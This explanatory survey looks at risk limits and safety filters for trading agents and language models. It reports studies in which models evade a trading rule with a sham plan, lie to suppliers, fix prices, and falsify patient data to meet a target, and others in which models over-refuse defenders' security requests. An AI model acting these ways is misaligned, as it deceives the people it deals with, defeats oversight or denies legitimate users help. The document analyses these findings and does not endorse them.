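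CVaR also never penalises diversification, whereas VaR can. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100, each has a 95% VaR of zero, but together their VaR is 100 because the chance of at least one default is 7.8%. CVaR's weakness is that estimating it requires data on rare events, and 1,000 days of trading include only ten days in the worst 1%.

### Agents trained with a risk penalty

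Several recent studies put a risk term into the agent's training objective instead of filtering its trades.

For market makers, the penalty term in the reward is usually on inventory. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) trained agents in a simulated stock market, testing inventory factors from 0 to 100 in the reward. The thesis also includes a method that estimates the trade-off curve by searching for a set of policies in which no policy beats another on every objective.

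The risk of holding a given inventory depends on who else is trading. Jafree and colleagues tested a trained market maker against a trader who split a large order into small, regular pieces, and measured results by the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility). The market maker scored 129 when no such order was present. Simulated ratios are far higher than those in real markets, so only the comparison between scores matters. It scored 59 against a small buy order and 4 against a small sell order. The score fell below −90 when the other trader's volume was about 1.8 times that of the rest of the market.

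Jafree and colleagues then trained a version of the agent against a moderate order and told it whether the order was to buy or sell. It learned to hold a median of 6 units of stock while the other trader was buying and pushing up the price. It should have cut its inventory during sell orders, but even with this information it held a median of 4 units, compared with 0 when no large order was present.

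Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces*, penalises tail losses directly. (An option is a contract whose value depends on the later price of something else, such as a share index.) The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\Big]-\lambda\,\text{CVaR}_q(L),\qquad \text{CVaR}_q(L)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-\eta,0)]}{1-q}\Big\},$$

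where $R_t$ is the reward, $L$ the trading loss and $\lambda$ the weight on tail risk. The best $\eta$ is the VaR, and the remaining term adds the average excess beyond it. This form lets an agent learn from sampled losses. The reward also penalises inventory and any quoted prices that would give other traders a riskless profit.

Zhang phases in the penalties during training, so the agent first learns to earn revenue and then to control its risk. That order may help avoid the problem in HASARD, where agents penalized severely from the start learned to do nothing. In simulation, the agent made a profit in most parts of the trading day, and changing $\lambda$ changed the size of its worst losses. Zhang did not test the agent on live data.

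*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses real prices. Its simulated desk builds up positions in options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by buying from and selling to clients. The standard defence is *delta hedging*, which means trading the index each day so that small price moves no longer change the total value of the desk's holdings. The agent chooses what fraction of this hedge to apply, from −0.2 to 2, and trains to minimise the average loss in the worst 5% of 40-day periods.

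Chen and colleagues trained the agent on data from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on 2018 to August 2023. Its tail loss was 77.7, compared with 80.2 for delta hedging, an improvement of 3.1%. The result varied with the market:

| Market over the 40 days | Tail loss, agent | Tail loss, delta hedging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile, falling | 184.0 | 201.9 | −8.9% |
| Calm, falling | 64.6 | 67.6 | −4.4% |
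| Calm, rising | 54.7 | 50.9 | +7.4% |
| Volatile, rising | 134.6 | 122.5 | +9.9% |

The agent had learned to favor positions that gain when prices fall, especially after prices had already fallen. This works like insurance, and it reduced profit by an average of 0.65 per period, or about 0.26 for each point of tail loss removed. An owner who judged the agent during a rising market would see only the lost profit.

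A simple rule that kept the hedge near 95% of the standard delta hedge reduced tail loss by 1.3 and raised average profit by 0.41. Delta hedging was therefore below the trade-off curve in this test, and about half of the agent's safety gain could be achieved while increasing average profit.

The evidence for the gain is weak. All the test periods come from one stretch of history, and many overlap. Chen and colleagues found a 95% interval for the improvement of 1.1 to 3.8 when they resampled by starting date. When they resampled three-month blocks, which better reflects the overlap, the interval was −2.1 to 8.1, so the true effect could be zero.

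The same study offers a small test of the argument against VaR. An agent trained to improve its 95% VaR also reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of periods by 1.9. It did not shift its losses into the extreme tail, but it had little opportunity to, because it could only scale a hedge, not choose which options to sell.

### Language models trading real money

In Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the startup Nof1, language models trade with real money and without human help. In the first season, from 18 October to early November 2025, six models received $10,000 each to trade contracts on six cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices and its account details and chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close. All had the same instructions, and the stated goal was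 to maximise profit.

The models largely set their own risk limits. Each trade needed a stop-loss, a profit target and a condition for abandoning the plan, but the model chose all three, along with the size of the position. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at a price of $108,026 per coin, with a stop-loss at $106,361 and a target of $111,000. A fall to the stop-loss, about 1.5%, would have cost it about a tenth of its account.

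By Kelly's formula, risking a tenth of the account is right if the price has a 42% chance of reaching the target before the stop-loss. If prices move at random, the chance is 36% and the right stake is zero. The trade therefore depended on the model having a six-percentage-point advantage over chance, which nobody had shown. The trade reached its target and earned about $1,800 before fees.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared, and notes that the contest's website showed worse figures. A review on the Chinese portal Sina, 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), reports returns that imply different balances for four of the models:

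| Model | Balance shared by the founder | Balance implied by the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for OpenAI's model, which matches the right-hand column. The two winners and the last-place model are the same in both sets of figures, as is the six models' combined loss of nearly 30%.

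Qwen took the largest positions in Nof1's tests and reported the highest confidence, and it won. Contest theory would predict this for a short contest judged by rank, but luck explains it equally well. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same assets with similar leverage. In late October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, random trading did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, at least one would do that well 47% of the time.

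DeepSeek then lost almost all of its gains. A trigger that sold everything after a 25% fall from the peak would have left DeepSeek with at least $15,000, if it could have sold at the trigger price. But the same trigger might have fired earlier in the season and prevented the gains, so its benefit is easy to overstate in hindsight.

Nof1's trial runs also showed how a model can evade a crude rule. In one version, the model could not choose "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, wrote a complaint about this limit in its reasoning, issued a new trading plan with no real change, and then went back to holding.

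### Four modes, one run each

Season 1.5, in late November and early December 2025, came closer to an experiment on risk limits. Eight models traded contracts based on US technology shares in four modes at once, with $10,000 for each model in each mode. Lu and Wang, in *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science project that quotes Nof1's descriptions, set out the modes:

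- **New Baseline** used an improved prompt and more data, including news.
- **Monk Mode** emphasised preserving capital, with guidance on risk and fewer trades.
- **Situational Awareness** showed each model its rank and made first place the goal.
- **Max Leverage** forced every trade to use leverage of 20 on the Nasdaq index and 10 on other assets.

Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the mode that showed it its rank. It returned 34.59% in that mode, compared with 12.11% across all four modes, according to 新浪网. Grok made 158 trades when shown its rank, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

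Lu and Wang's results do not establish that knowing its rank helped Grok, or that caution helps in general. DeepSeek lost $5,053 in the baseline mode and gained $730 in Monk Mode, which instructed it to preserve capital, over a period that included about a week on either side of the official contest. But Monk Mode did not clearly make DeepSeek more cautious. Its average leverage was 9.4 in both modes, and it paid 47% more in fees in Monk Mode, although it made somewhat fewer trades in the few days for which Lu and Wang had counts. An instruction to preserve capital is also weaker than a filter, because a model can ignore it.

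One run per model and mode can establish little, as a rough calculation shows. If a share index moves by about 1% on a typical day, an account with leverage of 9.4 moves by about 9.4%. Over the 21 trading days that Lu and Wang studied, the standard deviation of the result is then about 43 percentage points, and that of the difference between two independent runs is about 61. DeepSeek's 58-point gap is smaller than that standard deviation. Detecting a true difference of ten points between two modes would take roughly 150 runs of each, spread over different periods.

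The best of 32 noisy results will look impressive even if no model has any skill. A better test of the rank mode would compare the same model's leverage when it is ahead and when it is behind, since contest theory predicts that competitors take more risk when they are behind. 新浪网 notes that the results cannot show whether Grok traded less because it saw its rank. Nof1 acknowledged similar problems with the first season, including its small sample and short duration. The next season is supposed to run longer, but it had not started by late November 2026.

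In another live contest, a six-week test reported by the University of Hong Kong, Kimi K2.5 managed its risk more carefully than the heavily leveraged models and earned the best return. GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low, which limited both its gains and its volatility. According to a count cited by ThinkAdvisor, the median model made money in only two of 11 trading contests.

Published simulations are often harder to trust than these contests, because many leave out trading costs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found trading costs reported for only 47 of 80 systems tested in simulated or live trading. In Nof1's early trials, fees affected the models' results more than anything else did. A simulation without fees overstates the profit from frequent trading, and therefore also the profit lost by limiting it.

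### Knight Capital

The best-known case of a missing limit involved ordinary software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, the firm started using new code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician had failed to install the code on one of eight servers. On that server, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old, unused function, which kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled.

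According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) 2013 order against Knight, the system then made some four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million and needed investors to rescue it within days.

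Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected these trades, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, so nothing blocked them. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen, and they had no clear procedure for shutting the system down. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

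The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, required controls that would have prevented Knight's loss. A broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders before sending them and reject any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

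The rule also removes a reason to go without a filter. Every check takes time, and in fast markets a few millionths of a second can decide who gets a trade. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges with no checks at all, which made those customers slightly faster than a firm that added checks on its own. Because the rule applies to every broker, no firm can legally gain speed by leaving the checks out.

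## Language models in contests and security work

Applying a position limit only requires comparing two numbers, but applying a safeguard to a language model requires judging what a piece of text will lead to. These safeguards take three main forms. A *refusal habit* is the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests. A *classifier* is a separate model that scores each request or reply and blocks those above a threshold. A *rule in the prompt* is an instruction that forbids something, such as disclosing patients' records.

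Only the classifier works like the filters in earlier sections. A model's tendency to refuse is part of its policy, like the trained caution of the racing drones, so an owner cannot simply switch it off to measure its effect on performance. With a rule in the prompt, the same model proposes the action and decides whether the rule forbids it. Alpha Arena's Monk Mode relied on such a rule, so a model told to preserve its capital could still bet heavily.

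An overly conservative filter on a language model refuses harmless requests. The safe set has no counterpart for language models, because nobody has equations for what people will do with an answer. The harm also depends on who is asking. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about the same malicious program, and the answer could help the engineer protect a network or help the criminal break into it. A filter that uses only the text of the request can't tell them apart, so it can't be perfect however good its classifier is.

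Such a filter can only weigh the two groups against each other. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who send a certain request are attackers, that helping a defender is worth $B$, and that helping an attacker does harm $H$. Answering is better than refusing if

$$(1-q)B>qH,\quad\text{or}\quad q<\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If $H$ is 20 times $B$, the model should answer only when fewer than one sender in 21 is an attacker. When the share of attackers is slightly above that, a correctly set filter turns away almost 20 defenders for every attacker it stops.

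Refusal is also a safe default only where doing nothing is safe, as it is in most conversations. An agent that does nothing in a contest usually loses, and one that does nothing while defending a network under attack leaves the intruder inside.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games in which a player's achievements conflict with ethical behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents playing these games often chose deceptive, power-seeking or harmful actions to earn more reward. But the conflict is built into the games, so the benchmark cannot show how often deceit helps an agent elsewhere.

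In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the same conflict in settings closer to real markets. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each compared two messages, explained their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the messages most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

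Each trained model competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and stories, and GPT-4o flagged messages that misrepresented a product or spread disinformation:

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
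| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The harms look larger as relative increases than as absolute ones because the starting rates were low. Llama's misleading pitches rose by 14%, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. The paper's abstract pairs this 14% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The rise in Qwen's disinformation is more serious, at about three extra posts in every 100.

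It is also unclear how much the false claims helped. Qwen's flagged sales pitches increased by two-fifths with almost no gain in sales, while Llama won more attention on social media with fewer false posts. The experiment compares trained models with untrained ones, not honest messages with dishonest ones, so some of the falsehoods may be a by-product of livelier writing. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and never received the product, so a false claim could not lead to a return or a bad review. Like the simulated dogfights, the contest left out a consequence that would normally discourage the behaviour.

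### A year of vending machines

Some of those disadvantages appear in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer simulation in which a language model has $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

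Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports how three new models behaved as well as what they earned. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The balances are averages over about six solo runs and four Arena games:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Conduct |
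|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Did not take part | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |

A single lie could save an agent money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 each but told a new supplier by email that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. A filter that blocked the email would have cost the model up to 35 cents a can, unless honest bargaining had won the same discount.

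Over a whole year, though, the most scrupulous model made the most money. All three models in this Arena lied, so it did not test whether honesty loses. An earlier one came closer. GPT-5.5 quoted only true prices and refunded every customer, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and refunded nobody, and GPT-5.5 still earned more. (It did take part in price cartels.)

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 engaged in less misconduct than earlier Claude models and also earned less. It also handled hostile agents poorly, so it may have earned less because others cheated it rather than because it stopped cheating. Opus 5 colluded in a July 2026 Arena game, according to TechFeed, but did not finish first. It earned about $7,000, compared with about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

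These comparisons show that a very capable model can be honest and still win. They don't show how much more it would have earned by lying, because none of them varies a model's honesty while keeping its business skill the same.

Price-fixing is a different kind of misconduct, because it helps the rivals who join in as well. In Andon Labs' tests, Opus 5 suggested or entered a cartel every time it played in the Arena, six games in total. Opus 5.5 weighed up colluding some thirty times and always decided against it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion in its Arena test. In separate business simulations, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. (A gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of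 the time.)

Banning every model from fixing prices lowers all their profits, mostly to customers' benefit, and does not necessarily change which model wins. A model that refuses while the others collude can undercut their prices, so refusing may even help it.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each commanding a European power, negotiate before every move. They don't have to keep their promises, so scrupulous players seem likely to lose. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play France in 20 games each, against six copies of a small model. The score rewards survival, territory and an early win.

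Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises made by four of the models in eight games and check them against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and scored 39.5, while Kimi K2 broke 51.2% and scored 40.6. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so breaking more promises had no clear benefit.

The rates probably overstate how often the models meant to deceive. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, and the tested models' orders were invalid 6% to 14% of the time. Promises to support another player's unit were among the most often broken (66% to 76%), and support orders are also the orders models most often get wrong.

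OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as it grew powerful, and Duffy and colleagues suspected that this made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they removed negotiation from the game, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant, to 3.1, which was. But the published p-values imply that the 2.45-point increase is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence that goodwill held o3 back.

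A separate experiment put one model in charge of Turkey, with every other player hostile to it, and assigned it a method of persuasion. Lying and sincere apology both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, so a ban on lying would still have left the model an effective option. The other players all ran on the same small model, which may be unusually susceptible to these methods.

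The largest effect in the study involved caution rather than honesty. Small models often ordered their units to stay where they were. A stronger prompt told them that holding still never wins and gave more examples of support orders. With it, one small model won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3 of 10. The prompt also gave better tactical instructions, so only part of the gain came from boldness. Still, an owner who sees such a result learns that changing a few sentences, which is even easier than changing a number in a configuration file, can turn a losing agent into a winning one.

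### Agents under performance targets

A business is more likely to give an AI agent a target than an opponent. Li and colleagues built 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule is the only or easiest way for the agent to reach its target.

In one task, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify. The other 25 have a test result just above the limit, and the agent has permission to edit the files. One model decided without any evidence that the 25 results were typing errors and overwrote them all. An honest agent invites 30 people and misses the target, so the whole handicap in this task comes from the constraint itself.

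Each workplace comes in two versions. One states the target, and the other insists that the agent reach it. Li and colleagues ran 12 models, most of them from early 2026, and had four leading models judge how serious any violation was. The table shows how often half of them broke a constraint deliberately:

| Model | All runs | Target stated | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
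| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

The results in the top and third rows are surprising when compared with those from the vending machine test. Opus 4.7 broke no constraints in 80 runs here, but in the vending machine test it invented price quotes to gain an advantage over its suppliers. GPT-5.5 quoted honest prices in that test but broke constraints in a fifth of its runs here. A model's restraint in one setting is therefore poor evidence of its restraint in another.

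Even small changes of setting affect how often the models cheat. In two of the workplaces, the agent has almost the same task of checking experimental data against statistical thresholds and writing a report. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. An engineer can read and adjust a classifier's threshold, but the strength of a rule in the prompt seems to vary with every situation.

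Newer models do not reliably have lower violation rates. Li and colleagues compared nine of the models with their predecessors, and the rate fell in five families and rose in four. The only changes clearly larger than chance were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken constraints recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. This is the study's most useful finding for filter design. Like Knight Capital's unconnected position limit, this ability did not block any actions during the runs, but a second copy of the model might stop many violations by checking each action before it took effect. However, the judges saw complete runs, which made violations easier to recognise, and such a checker could also block honest actions.

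No humans check the benchmark's judges, and its scenarios are designed so that following the rules makes the targets harder to meet. The percentages measure how models behave under that pressure, not how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

### What refusals cost defenders

Safeguards can cause failures in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender at an authorised event, so every refusal on grounds of misuse was a mistake.

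Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These figures are too high because software counted the refusals by looking for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, it counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. If the same correction applied everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5%. The models are also old, and Campbell and colleagues give no figure for how the refusals affected the teams' scores.

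The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when the user mentioned being authorised, at 21.8% compared with 11.6%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat this claim as a warning sign because attackers often make it. Models should not accept the claim as proof of identity in any case, since anyone can type it.

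Campbell and colleagues conclude that models should reason about what the user intends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes judging a request by what the requested content would do. The framework rates a request on how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it helps defenders, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. The paper argues that current refusals stop honest defenders and let through attackers who hide their purpose. In one of its examples, three leading models refused one request and accepted another that differed only in its introduction.

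The content approach is harder to fool, because a user can lie about a purpose more easily than change what an answer can be used for. It estimates $B$ and $H$ in the formula above, along with how common legitimate requests are, but it cannot identify who sent a particular request.

A model's refusal may hurt an automated defender more than a human one, who can turn to other methods. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent handling an intrusion might instead fail and report the job as done. They did not test any agents, but the concern resembles the mismatch that made the filtered robot arm fail. An agent that has never practised recovering from a refusal may do no better than the arm did.

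### Removing knowledge from the training data

Developers can also remove material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. Even a user who gets past every refusal can then get less information about attacks from the model.

This method filters the training data rather than the finished model's actions, so an owner has no threshold to loosen. The model lacks the removed knowledge no matter who uses it, so a company that wanted to restore the missing ability for a hospital's security team would have to train the model again.

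The method suits a company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, and Forkast notes that users can quickly remove its safeguards. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a model's habit of refusing, though further training could bring back some of that knowledge.

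Open models already have abilities that a developer might want to remove. TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* that government evaluators judged Kimi K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had directed it and given it initial access. Developers can't recall weights after publishing them, so they have to remove such abilities before release. Doing so would also disadvantage defenders, who need to understand the same attacks.

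### Lighter safeguards for verified defenders

In a trusted-access programme, the AI company checks who users are before any conversation starts, to try to learn what the text of a request doesn't show. Approved users get a model that refuses less.

The case for such programmes is that refusals slow only the defenders. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose tools without safeguards, while defenders who work for law-abiding organisations mostly cannot. A defender under attack also has little time to find another source of help.

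Attackers who use unrestricted models avoid the filters that constrain defenders, but those models are weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open models and the leading closed ones at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An attacker who obtained a verified account for a leading closed model would eliminate that gap. The institute also warned that the growing abilities of open models create a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. That risk is a reason to give defenders better tools, but also to be careful about giving attackers more capable ones.

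The earlier formula shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose one request in ten comes from an attacker, helping a defender is worth 1, and helping an attacker does harm worth 20. Answering everyone is worth $0.9-2=-1.1$ per request, so the model should refuse. If a programme approves 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers, answering only approved users is worth $0.81-0.10=0.71$. If stolen or borrowed accounts let half the attackers in, the value falls to $0.81-1.00=-0.19$, and refusing everyone is better again. The value is zero when about 40% of attackers get through.

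The harm $H$ should also exclude anything the attacker could have done anyway. If open models already supply three-quarters of the help, $H$ falls from 20 to 5, and answering everyone is worth 0.4 per request even without checks. Supporters of lighter safeguards tend to assume that $H$ is small for this reason, while opponents tend to assume that it is large because one successful intrusion can affect thousands of people. Neither estimate is based on good measurements, and both change as open models improve.

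Verification also favours large firms, which can prove who they are more easily than a volunteer who maintains free software or a small clinic with one technician. Weakly defended organisations like the clinic are the ones that Kimi K3 could already attack. A programme that admitted only established companies would leave such volunteers and clinics subject to the strictest safeguards.

The user's identity hardly matters for some requests, such as how to close unused connections on one's own server. The answer helps a defender a great deal and an attacker very little, so the model should give it to anyone who asks. A strong identity check is justified when a user wants help breaking into a system. The models that Campbell and colleagues studied did nearly the opposite, refusing requests about hardening systems more often than any others.

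## How safety thresholds come to be loosened

When a company gives verified defenders a model that refuses less, it loosens a filter on purpose and for a stated reason. Other thresholds loosen gradually, through small changes that each look sensible to the people who make them.

### Daily costs and rare crashes

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis drives a million miles a month, and its filter brakes needlessly once every thousand miles, which annoys a thousand passengers a month. The engineers then loosen the threshold, which halves the needless braking but adds one serious crash every 20 million miles on average.

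Complaints fall by 500 in the first month, but the harm usually takes longer to appear. The chance of no extra crash is $e^{-6/20}$, or 74%, over the first six months and 55% over the first year. A team that reviews the change after a year will probably see fewer complaints and no added harm, and may take this as a reason to loosen the threshold again. After five steps like this, the fleet will have an extra crash every four months on average.

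Each step also prevents fewer complaints than the last (500, then 250, then 125) but adds the same risk. An owner who knew both numbers would stop loosening the threshold once the drop in complaints was no longer worth the extra harm. But the team can only guess at the harm, even though it can measure the drop in complaints within a month.

A safety filter reduces an agent's chance of winning most when its rivals are close. In the earlier formula for that chance, $\Phi(m/s)$ with $s=1$, loosening the filter enough to gain a tenth of a point adds 4 percentage points if the rivals are level, but only half a percentage point if the agent is already two points ahead. If a level rival then loosens its own filter by the same amount, both are back at 50% and both are more likely to crash. Neither wants to tighten its filter alone, because it would lose the same 4 percentage points.

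### Drift and false alarms

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organisation works in a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work. Both pressures move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and so towards accidents.

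People usually can't see how close the accident boundary is. A well-protected system has several defences, so removing one has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, because the same pressures would use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and train people to work near it.

The model fits many disasters, but Rasmussen built it largely from accident investigations, which over-represent organisations that drifted too far. It does not predict how fast an organisation will drift, or how many organisations drift partway and then stop.

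False alarms add to the pressure because they make a safeguard look useless. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave people alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were genuine, so they ignored many real ones.

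Experts doing real work may cope better with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts and classified 45% as false. Control centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the genuine ones. False alarms are therefore more dangerous when people cannot check them quickly, or when someone switches off the safeguard because of them. The designers of the F-16's ground-collision system reduced the temptation to switch it off by making it intervene so late that attentive pilots would rarely notice it.

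### Three changes that look alike

An owner can loosen a filter in three ways, and in each case the agent gets more freedom:

| Change | Performance | Actual harm | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove conservatism | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Move along the trade-off curve | Rises | Rises | Rises, perhaps years later |
| Redefine the measure of harm | Rises if the agent uses the extra room | Rises if the agent uses the extra room | Stays the same or falls |

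Removing conservatism is justified if evidence shows that harm stays the same. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² loses time needlessly if its filter assumes 6. Moving along the curve can also be justified, but someone has to decide that the gain is worth the harm, and the people at risk may disagree. Redefining the measure is legitimate when the new measure is more accurate. Otherwise it hides a move along the curve, possibly even from the owner.

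### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a threshold that Uber had deliberately relaxed.

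If the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision, it waited one second before acting. During this *action suppression*, the software checked the hazard and looked for a way round it, or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres needlessly.

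The worry about false alarms was reasonable. If a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles and its software falsely detects one every 1,000, about 99% of its emergency stops are unnecessary, and each could cause a rear-end collision. But at 45 miles per hour, a car covers 20 metres during a one-second delay in braking.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
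| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 | Recognised the emergency and started the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Even after the delay, the software braked hard only if braking could still prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The NTSB found that this rule increased the danger of testing on public roads.

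Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under this limit, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 miles per hour. Under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour. Together, several limits on the brakes that looked cautious left the car almost unable to make an emergency stop.

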